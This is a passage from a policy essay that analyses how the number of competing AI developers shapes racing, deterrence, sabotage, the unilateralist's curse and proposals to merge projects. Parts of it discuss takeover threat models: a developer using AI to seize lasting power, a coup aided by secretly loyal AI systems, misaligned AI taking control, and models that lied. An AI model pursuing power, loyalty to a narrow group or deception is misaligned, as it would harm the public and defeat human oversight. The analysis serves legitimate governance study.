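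The proof relies on the worst case for striking, in which unseen parties attack an actor that strikes and help one that holds back. It therefore shows that any argument for striking has to include some assumption about unseen parties, unless every other choice would be fatal. Striking could still be the right choice in most cases. For an AI leader, the unseen parties could be a secret government project or a company with an unreleased model.

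### Rivals that combine

So far the rivals have only waited to see whether the leader would succeed. But balance-of-power theory in international relations predicts that weaker states will join forces against a state that threatens to dominate them.

Several rivals can combine against the leader, which a single rival can't do, so their number can matter more than the size of the lead. If the leader controls 40% of the computing power and its rivals have 30%, 20% and 10%, no rival can match it alone, but the two largest together have 50%. Capability may not add up the way resources do. Three developers that are three, four and five months behind would not catch up with the leader just by agreeing to cooperate. They would need time to pool their chips and methods, and they would have little of it if the leader's advantage were compounding.

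Rivals resisting the leader also have to stay united. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a movement that resists the replacement of people by AI. If its opponent is strong enough, the movement is most likely to win when it is completely united, and its chance of winning falls towards zero as it splits into more parts. A crowded field can therefore resist better than a sparse one if its members combine, but worse if the same strength is divided among developers that each pursue their own interests. The difficulties of reaching and keeping an agreement also apply to alliances against the leader.

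The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. In 2007 the political scientist William Wohlforth and colleagues published eight case studies of international systems, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Some would-be hegemons faced an opposing coalition, while others absorbed their neighbours one at a time.

A puzzle about a three-person duel shows how much a third party can matter even without an alliance. The three players hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. They draw lots for the order of firing, then take turns in that order until one is left. A player may choose to fire into the ground.

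The weakest player does best to fire into the ground while the other two are standing, because hitting one would make it the other's only target. The two stronger players fire at each other, since each would rather face the weakest afterwards. Half the time, the perfect shot fires before its stronger opponent and eliminates it. The weakest then gets one shot at the perfect shot, which survives 50% of the time. In the other half of cases, the perfect shot survives only if the stronger opponent, who hits 80% of the time, and then the weakest, who hits 50% of the time, both miss. This happens 10% of the time.

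| Player's accuracy | Survival, duel of the top two | Survival, all three, order fixed by lot | Survival, all three, new draw before each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 29% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| 50% | | 52% | 36% |

Adding a third player who is weaker than the other two halves the strongest player's chance of survival, even though the gap between first and second hasn't changed, and the new player survives most often.

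The results of a three-way duel depend on its rules. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version in which the shooter is drawn at random before each shot. In this version the weakest player does better to fire at the strongest than into the ground, and still has the best chance of surviving, but only by a small margin. If the players first choose their accuracy one after another, the first chooses 50%, the second 100% and the third slightly under 50%. The third does best, surviving 42% of the time. If competition between AI developers worked this way, a developer might prefer not to look like the leader.

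But the weakest player loses its advantage if it is weak enough, an exception that *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* also mentions. With an accuracy of 10% instead of 50%, and the firing order set by lot, it survives only 11% of the time, while the player who never misses survives 54% of the time. This is another reason to count only near-peers and not every developer with a large computer.

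The duel can also test the reply that a single method could stop every rival. Suppose one shot from the strongest player removes both opponents at once. Waiting is now too dangerous for the weakest, so both opponents fire at the strongest whenever they get a turn before it. The strongest survives about 48% of the time, which is much better than 30% but still below the 60% it would have against the runner-up alone. A method that works on everybody removes the difficulty of stopping several rivals, but each of them still gets a chance to act first.

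Real rivals needn't fight until one is left, and the presence of a third may deter any of them from starting, because whoever removes one opponent becomes the obvious target of the other. A leader can also try to make resistance seem unnecessary. Adversaries that feared a decisive US advantage might be tempted into a preventive war, so *Demonstrating Restraint* considers ways for the United States to reassure them, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of its AI models. A public commitment can be made to nineteen rivals as easily as to one, although each of them has to believe it.

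### Threatened sabotage with more than two states

Some writers hope that fear of resistance will deter anyone from trying for such an advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state doesn't make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Their argument is about states, mainly the United States and China, but they write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if *any* rival judges the risk unacceptable. If so, the number of rivals matters a great deal.

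The number of states that can deter others by threatening sabotage differs from the number of near-peer developers, because a state can make that threat without having a frontier developer of its own. There may be many more such states than the two close to the frontier in December 2026.

More deterrers make the threat stronger. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), which models a coalition facing one adversary, finds that the adversary attacks only if the chance of retaliation is below

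B/(B + C)

where B is its gain if nobody retaliates and C its loss if somebody does. The same condition can describe a state deciding whether to race. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. Suppose each rival would recognise a dangerous project and disable it with an independent probability of 40%. One rival is then not enough to deter the project, but two are, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 64%.

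Each additional deterrer can also mistake a harmless project for a threat. The table adds a 5% chance of this mistake for each of three rivals and assumes that a vote decides what happens to the project.

| Who has to decide to act | Dangerous project stopped | Harmless project attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 78% | 14% |
| Two of three | 35% | 0.7% |
| All three | 6% | 0.01% |

Only the first rule passes the 50% threshold, but it also produces by far the most mistakes. States could adopt a voting rule, and *Collective deterrence* examines which rule would serve a coalition best. But a state that loses the vote can still act alone, so the first rule is the realistic one among sovereign rivals.

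Every state with a project is both a watcher and a possible target, so two states make two pairs of watcher and target, three make six, and five make twenty. If each pair has a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 4% with two states, 11% with three and 33% with five.

A defender with several rivals may also be unable to tell which one attacked it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem. The defender may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. All three mistakes have occurred. In 1998 the American defence department first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran spent months blaming faulty parts and incompetence for damage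 that a computer worm was doing to its centrifuges.

The more suspects there are, the less sure the victim can be, from the same evidence, who is responsible. Suppose all suspects are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence fits the culprit nine times better than it fits any other suspect. The victim can then be 90% sure with two suspects, 82% with three, 75% with four, 69% with five and 32% with twenty. If it retaliates only when it is at least 80% sure, the culprit will escape retaliation when there are four or more suspects.

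Baliga and colleagues found that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, so they attack more too. For example, three equally aggressive suspects each carry a third of the suspicion. If one doubles its rate of attack, its share rises to a half and the others' shares drop to a quarter each. As Wolitzky told MIT News, "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." A defender that watches only its main rival gives the others more freedom to attack, and their attacks draw suspicion away from the main rival.

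Some suspects go further and pose as someone else. American officials say Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a race with three states, the third could sabotage the leader and let the runner-up take the blame, which isn't possible with only two. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attacks easier or harder to attribute. AI may help investigators digest large amounts of evidence, but attribution gets harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or copy one another's style.

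Better investigation doesn't always strengthen deterrence, either. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, reducing false alarms does, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it. A defender that can commit in advance does best by retaliating more after some attacks and possibly less after the most ambiguous ones.

Poor attribution both helps and harms MAIM. It makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, so a reckless project is more likely to be stopped. But it also makes unjustified sabotage safer and a victim more likely to retaliate against the wrong state. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the attribution problem and want states to set out clear escalation ladders, so that each knows what response to expect. That is manageable for two states, but five would have ten pairwise relationships to work out.

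Critics doubt that the threat is strong enough even between two rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But it adds that states might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that sabotage would slow progress but not stop it permanently. If projects became well protected against covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

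*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That is plausible as a claim about motives, and it would apply to a third or fourth power too. But it doesn't settle whether the powers could correctly judge when this was happening.

American policy could also weaken MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a clear posture for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI systems as a significant gap, and recommends credible commitments to respond, for example with sanctions. A posture that deterred all sabotage would remove the threat on which MAIM depends.

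### When any one of several can act

The unilateralist's curse, which makes a holdout likely when many developers are asked to halt, also applies to decisive acts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes actors who care only about the common good, each of whom makes its own honest estimate of whether an act would do more good than harm.

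Say the act would in fact be harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p, and if their errors are independent, all n refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5% chance (p) of misjudging a harmful act and taking it, the chance that at least one acts is 14% with three actors, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of the harm. If the actors' estimates have normally distributed errors and the act is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, each actor misjudges it about 16% of the time, and four actors bring the chance that at least one acts to about 50%.

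One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer may likewise consider a decisive act because of what it believes about a rival.

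As developers are added, the curse makes attempts at a decisive act more likely, but each attempt is less likely to succeed because the developer making it has to stop more rivals. The next table combines the two effects, assuming that each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act and that whoever acts has a 90% chance of stopping each rival. It counts only the first attempt.

| Developers | Somebody tries | The attempt succeeds, if made | Successful act | Failed attempt |
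|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 81% | 12% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 66% | 15% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 9% | 55% |

The chance of a successful act hardly changes, but the chance of a failed one rises from 3% to 55%. A failed attempt could mean open conflict with rivals that still have their AI. Developers far behind the leader would have less than a 90% chance against each rival, so the real share of failures could be higher. If a single method worked on every rival, the chance of a successful act would rise instead, reaching 58% with twenty developers.

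More attempts add the most risk when developers' errors are independent. But AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. For example, half of each developer's 5% chance of error might come from a mistake that all of them make at once.

| Actors | Somebody acts, independent errors | Half the error shared | All the error shared |
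|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 5% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful. If five actors with independent errors took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve the act about 0.1% of the time. If half the error were shared, they would wrongly approve it at least 2.5% of the time, however many actors voted.

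### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can share their information and reasoning before deciding, but rivals may not want to reveal what they know, and they may still disagree afterwards. Alternatively, each can adjust its own estimate of the act's value without talking to anyone. An actor's decision makes a difference only when all the others have decided not to act, so it should ask how good the act is likely to be given that everyone else was less optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above 0, but each of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and each of four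 at least 1.

The third way is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, by following an existing law, holding a vote, or guessing how a vote would go. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped experiments on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines. They largely reached agreement at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

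It is hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, the result may favour action, because anyone who thought the capability a bad idea and never built it is excluded. For a decisive act, nearly everyone affected would be excluded too. Bostrom and colleagues add that four nations that agree to respect a vote might reasonably exclude a fifth that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

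The main objection is historical, since many advances began with people whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have done good overall in the past. They answer that people may remember successful independent acts better than failed ones, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession.

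Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already deal with most cases. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because years of testing follow. The curse matters where such safeguards are missing, in particular for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong writes that future AI would combine all three.

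The cases seem best divided by whether others can correct the act. Mavericks such as whistleblowers and inventors do good on balance when others can see the result and undo the mistakes. A decisive act would by definition take away everyone else's ability to respond, so the mavericks' record is weak evidence about whether it would do good. Merging projects would leave fewer developers deciding separately whether to act, but it has drawbacks.

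### When everyone waits

Having more developers can also prevent an act that ought to happen. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block a joint project, as with the five vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic party can then stop a good plan. If each of twenty parties has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the plan fails 64% of the time.

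A different failure occurs when everyone agrees that somebody should act but each would rather let another do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose one volunteer is enough, the act is worth b to everyone, and it costs the volunteer c. When all behave alike and nobody can coordinate, each person holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the point at which volunteering and waiting are equally attractive. Nobody acts with probability

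(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two parties, 35% with three, 42% with five and 48% with twenty. Adding parties makes action less likely here, whereas in the unilateralist's curse it makes action more likely. The effect is reversed because these parties agree about the value of the act and disagree only about who should bear the cost.

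Resistance to a dominant leader could fail in this way, because every rival gains if someone confronts the leader, but the one that does so bears the retaliation. Each therefore has a reason to hold back, like the weakest player in the duel, who fires into the ground. Sabotaging a reckless project poses the same problem, since the saboteur takes the risk and every state shares the benefit. The reward from a bid for lasting power goes to whoever makes it, so the temptation to wait is much weaker.

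## Whether to reduce the number of developers on purpose

Governments and companies can deliberately change the number of close rivals, but reducing it may add little to the leader's lead. Mergers are the simplest example. Suppose a merged company is as capable as the better of the companies that formed it, and advances at that company's pace. The table applies this assumption to the crowded world (lags of 0, 3, 4, 5 and 12 months) and the sparse one (0, 3 and 12 months).

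| World and merger | Lags afterwards | Lead | N(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, no merger | 0, 3, 4, 5, 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Crowded, first and second merge | 0, 4, 5, 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Crowded, second and third merge | 0, 3, 5, 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Crowded, first four merge | 0, 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Sparse, first and second merge | 0, 12 | 12 | 0 |

Merging the top two developers quadruples the lead in the sparse world, but in the crowded world it adds only a month and leaves two near-peers.

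On the December 2026 profile, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would leave the lead at about a month, because Google is about as close as OpenAI. A single national project that absorbed all six American developers would lengthen the lead to 3.1 months, because Moonshot would then be the closest rival, and would cut the near-peer count from six or seven to one or two. Antitrust law would normally block such consolidation, so it would happen only if the government wanted it.

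In late 2026 the US government seemed to want many AI companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration plans to give that title to more than two dozen firms to help them sell abroad. Rivals including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also contributed to a shared research hub, the Genesis Mission Consortium, while remaining competitors. The hub has received $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) raises the possibility of public ownership, but even that wouldn't reduce the number of developers if the government held shares in several companies and left them separate.

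### Licences, chips, weights and pledges

A licensing system reduces the count if some developers can't afford to meet its conditions or the government turns them down. Those developers are more likely to be small and well behind the leader, so N(12) would probably fall more than N(3). The lead would change only if the runner-up had to wait for its licence or lost it. Some critics suspect that strict rules are meant to exclude competitors. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

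If tighter export controls on chips doubled the lag of every Chinese developer in the December profile, Moonshot's lag would be 6.2 months and the near-peer count would fall to five, while the leader's lead would stay at about a month. Supporters of the controls usually care more about the US lead over China, which would double. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. ChinaTalk quotes Amodei as saying that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important".

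Limits on publishing model weights would mainly slow developers that learn from other companies' models. The number of near-peer developers would gradually shrink as these developers fell further behind, but the leader's lead over other companies that already keep their weights private would stay the same. A limit in one country wouldn't achieve much. An American ban would stop Amazon from publishing the weights of its next model, but it wouldn't stop Moonshot. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, either.

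A developer can also remove itself from the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the runner-up in the crowded world kept such a promise, the number of developers would fall by one and the lead would grow from three months to four, plus whatever its help added. If a developer in third or fourth place did so, the number would also fall by one, but the lead would change only through the effect of its help.

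The promise becomes harder to apply as the number of rivals grows. Several projects could each have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, and the charter leaves the choice among them to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also have to accept that a competitor shared its values.

OpenAI may no longer intend to step aside for another developer. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that the company's new principles don't mention stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That cooperation would not reduce the number of developers.

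### The case for fewer

People who want fewer developers usually expect that a smaller number would race less. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that companies with few or no competitors are less likely to believe they are in a race, and that believing this can speed up development even if the incentives don't create a race. This is a reason for AI companies to merge with competitors, but not with suppliers. The 2013 race model gives another reason to want fewer developers, since short leads are less likely when there are fewer teams. An agreement or a halt would also need to bind fewer parties.

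Fewer developers would mean fewer places from which someone could steal a model's weights. A critic illustrates this in a comment on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of success against a single project. If there were three projects and the thieves divided their effort, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of getting at least one set of weights would be 70%.

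The same critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each project is another draw, and a single misaligned system could be catastrophic, because the critic thinks it is easier to destroy humanity or take control from it than to protect it. Racing raises the risk by adding misaligned systems to the urn and encouraging more draws, but the argument doesn't depend on racing, because several careful developers who never hurried would still make more draws than a single developer.

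The critic doubts that a lead gives much protection if one developer builds an aligned system and another builds a misaligned one three months later. On this view, it would be better to inspect each system closely, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build more only when the odds of alignment had improved. That requires someone with the authority to stop everyone else from building more systems.

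Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, proposes a similar policy from a different starting point, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to leaving it with oligarchs. But this objection is about who owns the companies, and a government could nationalise six of them without merging any.

### The case for more

The main objection to having a single developer is that nobody could stand up to it. Altman expresses a version of this worry in his principles, where he prefers power held "in a decentralized way by people" to superintelligence controlled by a handful of companies. Wider access to AI might decentralize power somewhat even with only a few developers, but that would depend on those developers being willing to share access.

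More developers also try more approaches. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues for an open research community whose members could reach the frontier without joining a large private lab. The community would have much less money than those labs, but Konwinski thinks scarcity could lead it to find alignment techniques and evaluations that the labs overlook.

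R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says that major technological revolutions always bring calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That is a reason to examine such proposals sceptically, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

It is also unclear whether the market will settle on one developer by itself. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several can, and *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) argues that AI is not one. But it also suggests that some market power can be good for innovation, and that measures against monopoly might raise prices or reduce quality in the long run. This is a better argument for having several developers than for having as many as possible.

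### One Western project or several

In the Forethought analysis, Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American", because they expect no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China. They call a field centralised only if a single project does all the pretraining.

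A single project would end racing between American companies, but the gain might be small, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. Competition can also lead companies to scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research and make safer products.

A single American project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling American chips might lengthen it and so give the United States more time to pause near the end. But China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. The American project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative than separate companies. A government that had justified the project as a way of beating China might find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

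The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target. It might also have more employees who could leak something, for example if three companies with 100 employees each were replaced by one project with 1,000.

The deciding factor for Davidson and Hadshar is the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have closer ties to the government and less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. Davidson and Hadshar think this would make a coup easier, for example by a small group that had built AI systems secretly loyal to it.

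Designers could try to limit the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from those who manage the risks, and prepared responses to an attempted power grab from within. Davidson and Hadshar would let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But they warn that such arrangements would depend on policy, and so would be easier to reverse than competition between companies whose survival depends on it. A government can also quickly weaken the separation between its own bodies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had staff at the federal AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, report informally to one of its offices.

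Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and guess that it would probably be bad on balance. They say they could be wrong because the government might be unable to secure several projects or regulate racing between them, or because China might not speed up much. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project.

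They reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They also propose preventing the leader from becoming dominant, for instance by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That policy would do the opposite of a merger by shortening the lead and probably raising the number of near-peer developers.

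One commenter thought the analysis had missed the biggest advantage of centralising, which is that it would slow everything down. If alignment needs more time, bureaucratic delay would be a benefit. The commenter cited nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after funding moved from many experiments to one favoured design, though others replied that the necessary materials and electronics didn't exist yet. Davidson preferred targeted restraint, because a project that is slow at everything may also be slow at safety.

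Supporters of a single project often cite the Manhattan Project, but the commenter who raised fusion pointed out that it had essentially no other Western bomb projects to merge. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Another commenter objected to who would be in charge, expecting President Trump to appoint someone who ignored the dangers. That objection applies to one government at one time, but any merged project would depend on whoever ran it.

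### A project shared between countries

An international project could reduce the danger of one government controlling everything. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would forbid frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. A monopoly, even a short one, would let the project slow down at critical moments.

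The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so it could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. If all nine founders agreed, their combined 67% would be just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Every founder would also have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres.

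Only one of the nine founders has developers in the December 2026 profile. If nobody else joined, the project would change the lag profile as an American merger would, to a lead of 3.1 months and one or two near-peers, but it would differ in who controlled the leader. The proposal invites China to join later, and if China did, the count would fall much further. Membership might also stop new rivals from appearing, because countries inside the project would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves, as a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes.

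The draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 170 times fewer operations, so this limit wouldn't remove an efficient developer from the race unless the treaty's members lowered it. They could lower it, but it would then cover many more companies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route, in which an American-led partnership with allies would eventually absorb private developers. Companies that stayed out could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power, but argues that power over AI is already heavily concentrated.

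The Intelsat proposal's writer has become less sure of it, and in a footnote gives more weight than before to the possibilities that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes an alternative that wouldn't merge any developers. When AI reached agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. On the December profile, such a pause would use up about a third of the US lead over China.

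### One dominant AI or many

The choice looks different when we consider how many powerful AI systems will exist after the race. In a 2026 essay, the AI blogger Beren contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one system ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems of roughly equal power coexist. A single developer can run several different systems, so this distinction is not the same as the one between one developer and many.

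If one system will take over, its developer has to align it on the first attempt, but with many systems, people can learn from a flawed one and do better with its successors. Beren thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. However, in a world of many systems, those that devote resources to helping humans may lose ground to those that devote everything to growth, so even a well-aligned population could drift away from human interests.

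For one system to become dominant, its capability has to double in much less time than its developer's lead. Beren notes that training a successor seems to take three to six months. With a one-month lead, as in December 2026, the leader couldn't finish training a successor before the runner-up matched the leader's current system. With the 3.1-month lead that an American merger would give, it might finish one, and with a year's lead it could finish two to four. Improvements that don't need a new training run could come faster.

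The same people would therefore decide whether to use the extra lead from a merger for safety work or to seize power. Beren points out that anyone who thinks a single dominant system would probably be bad has a reason to keep racing even with no hope of winning, because a close second place makes domination harder. That reasoning contradicts the usual advice to lengthen the lead, so people who agree about the dangers of racing can still disagree about mergers.

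### What the disagreement depends on

One dispute is about how similar developers' errors are. Davidson replied to the urn argument that one responsible developer might reduce the risk from the others. It could find a way to align AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that standard training is dangerous, or show that careful development can be profitable. The critic thought that, if these happened, the first would have about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, the second about 30% and the third about 20%. The critic also doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

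Suppose, adapting Davidson's own example, that each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment.

| Catastrophe happens if | One project | Five, independent errors | Five, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any project fails | 60% | 99% | 60% |
| Every project fails | 60% | 8% | 60% |

If all developers make the same mistakes, merging them makes no difference to either calculation. If their mistakes are independent, the number of developers matters a great deal, but its effect depends on whether one failure can do more harm than one success can prevent. Davidson thinks one success can currently prevent more harm than one failure can do, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. On that view, the best number of developers falls as AI improves.

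People also disagree about how a foreign rival would respond to a merger. The next table starts from an American lead of 3.1 months over Moonshot and covers a year at different paces for each side, where 1 is the pace before the merger.

| Pace of merged American project | Pace of Moonshot | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 9.1 months |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.9 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 months |
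| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 months |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | None after about nine months |

If the leader and the follower speed up equally, the lead still shrinks, because the follower crosses the same gap in less time. A merger that caused both to speed up equally would therefore leave the United States with fewer competing domestic developers but less lead time. Nobody has good evidence about which row is realistic.

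People also disagree about whether regulation can reduce racing without reducing the number of developers. Davidson and Hadshar consider this feasible, and recent proposals attempt it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, and that an updated bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum standard. Amodei takes a similar approach in his November essay, where he assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and concentrates on how they build it.

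The federal government may not cooperate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is difficult beyond a sovereign state's borders. Like American regulation, an American merger wouldn't bind Moonshot.

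The urn critic replied that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who could train what. Davidson answered that no single project would have sole control of the technology. The distinction matters because a regulator that can stop every developer reduces the number of draws from the urn, while the developers can still watch one another and compete for customers.

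The debate has also moved away from a choice between one project and many. In a later exchange, the critic pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had used them anyway, which is evidence against relying on consumers to reward safety. Davidson, who apparently wrote the reply, agreed and said he was more worried about racing than before. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. If the six American developers in the December profile merged into two, one led by Anthropic and the other by OpenAI or Google, the near-peer count would fall from six or seven to two or three, but the lead would still be about a month.
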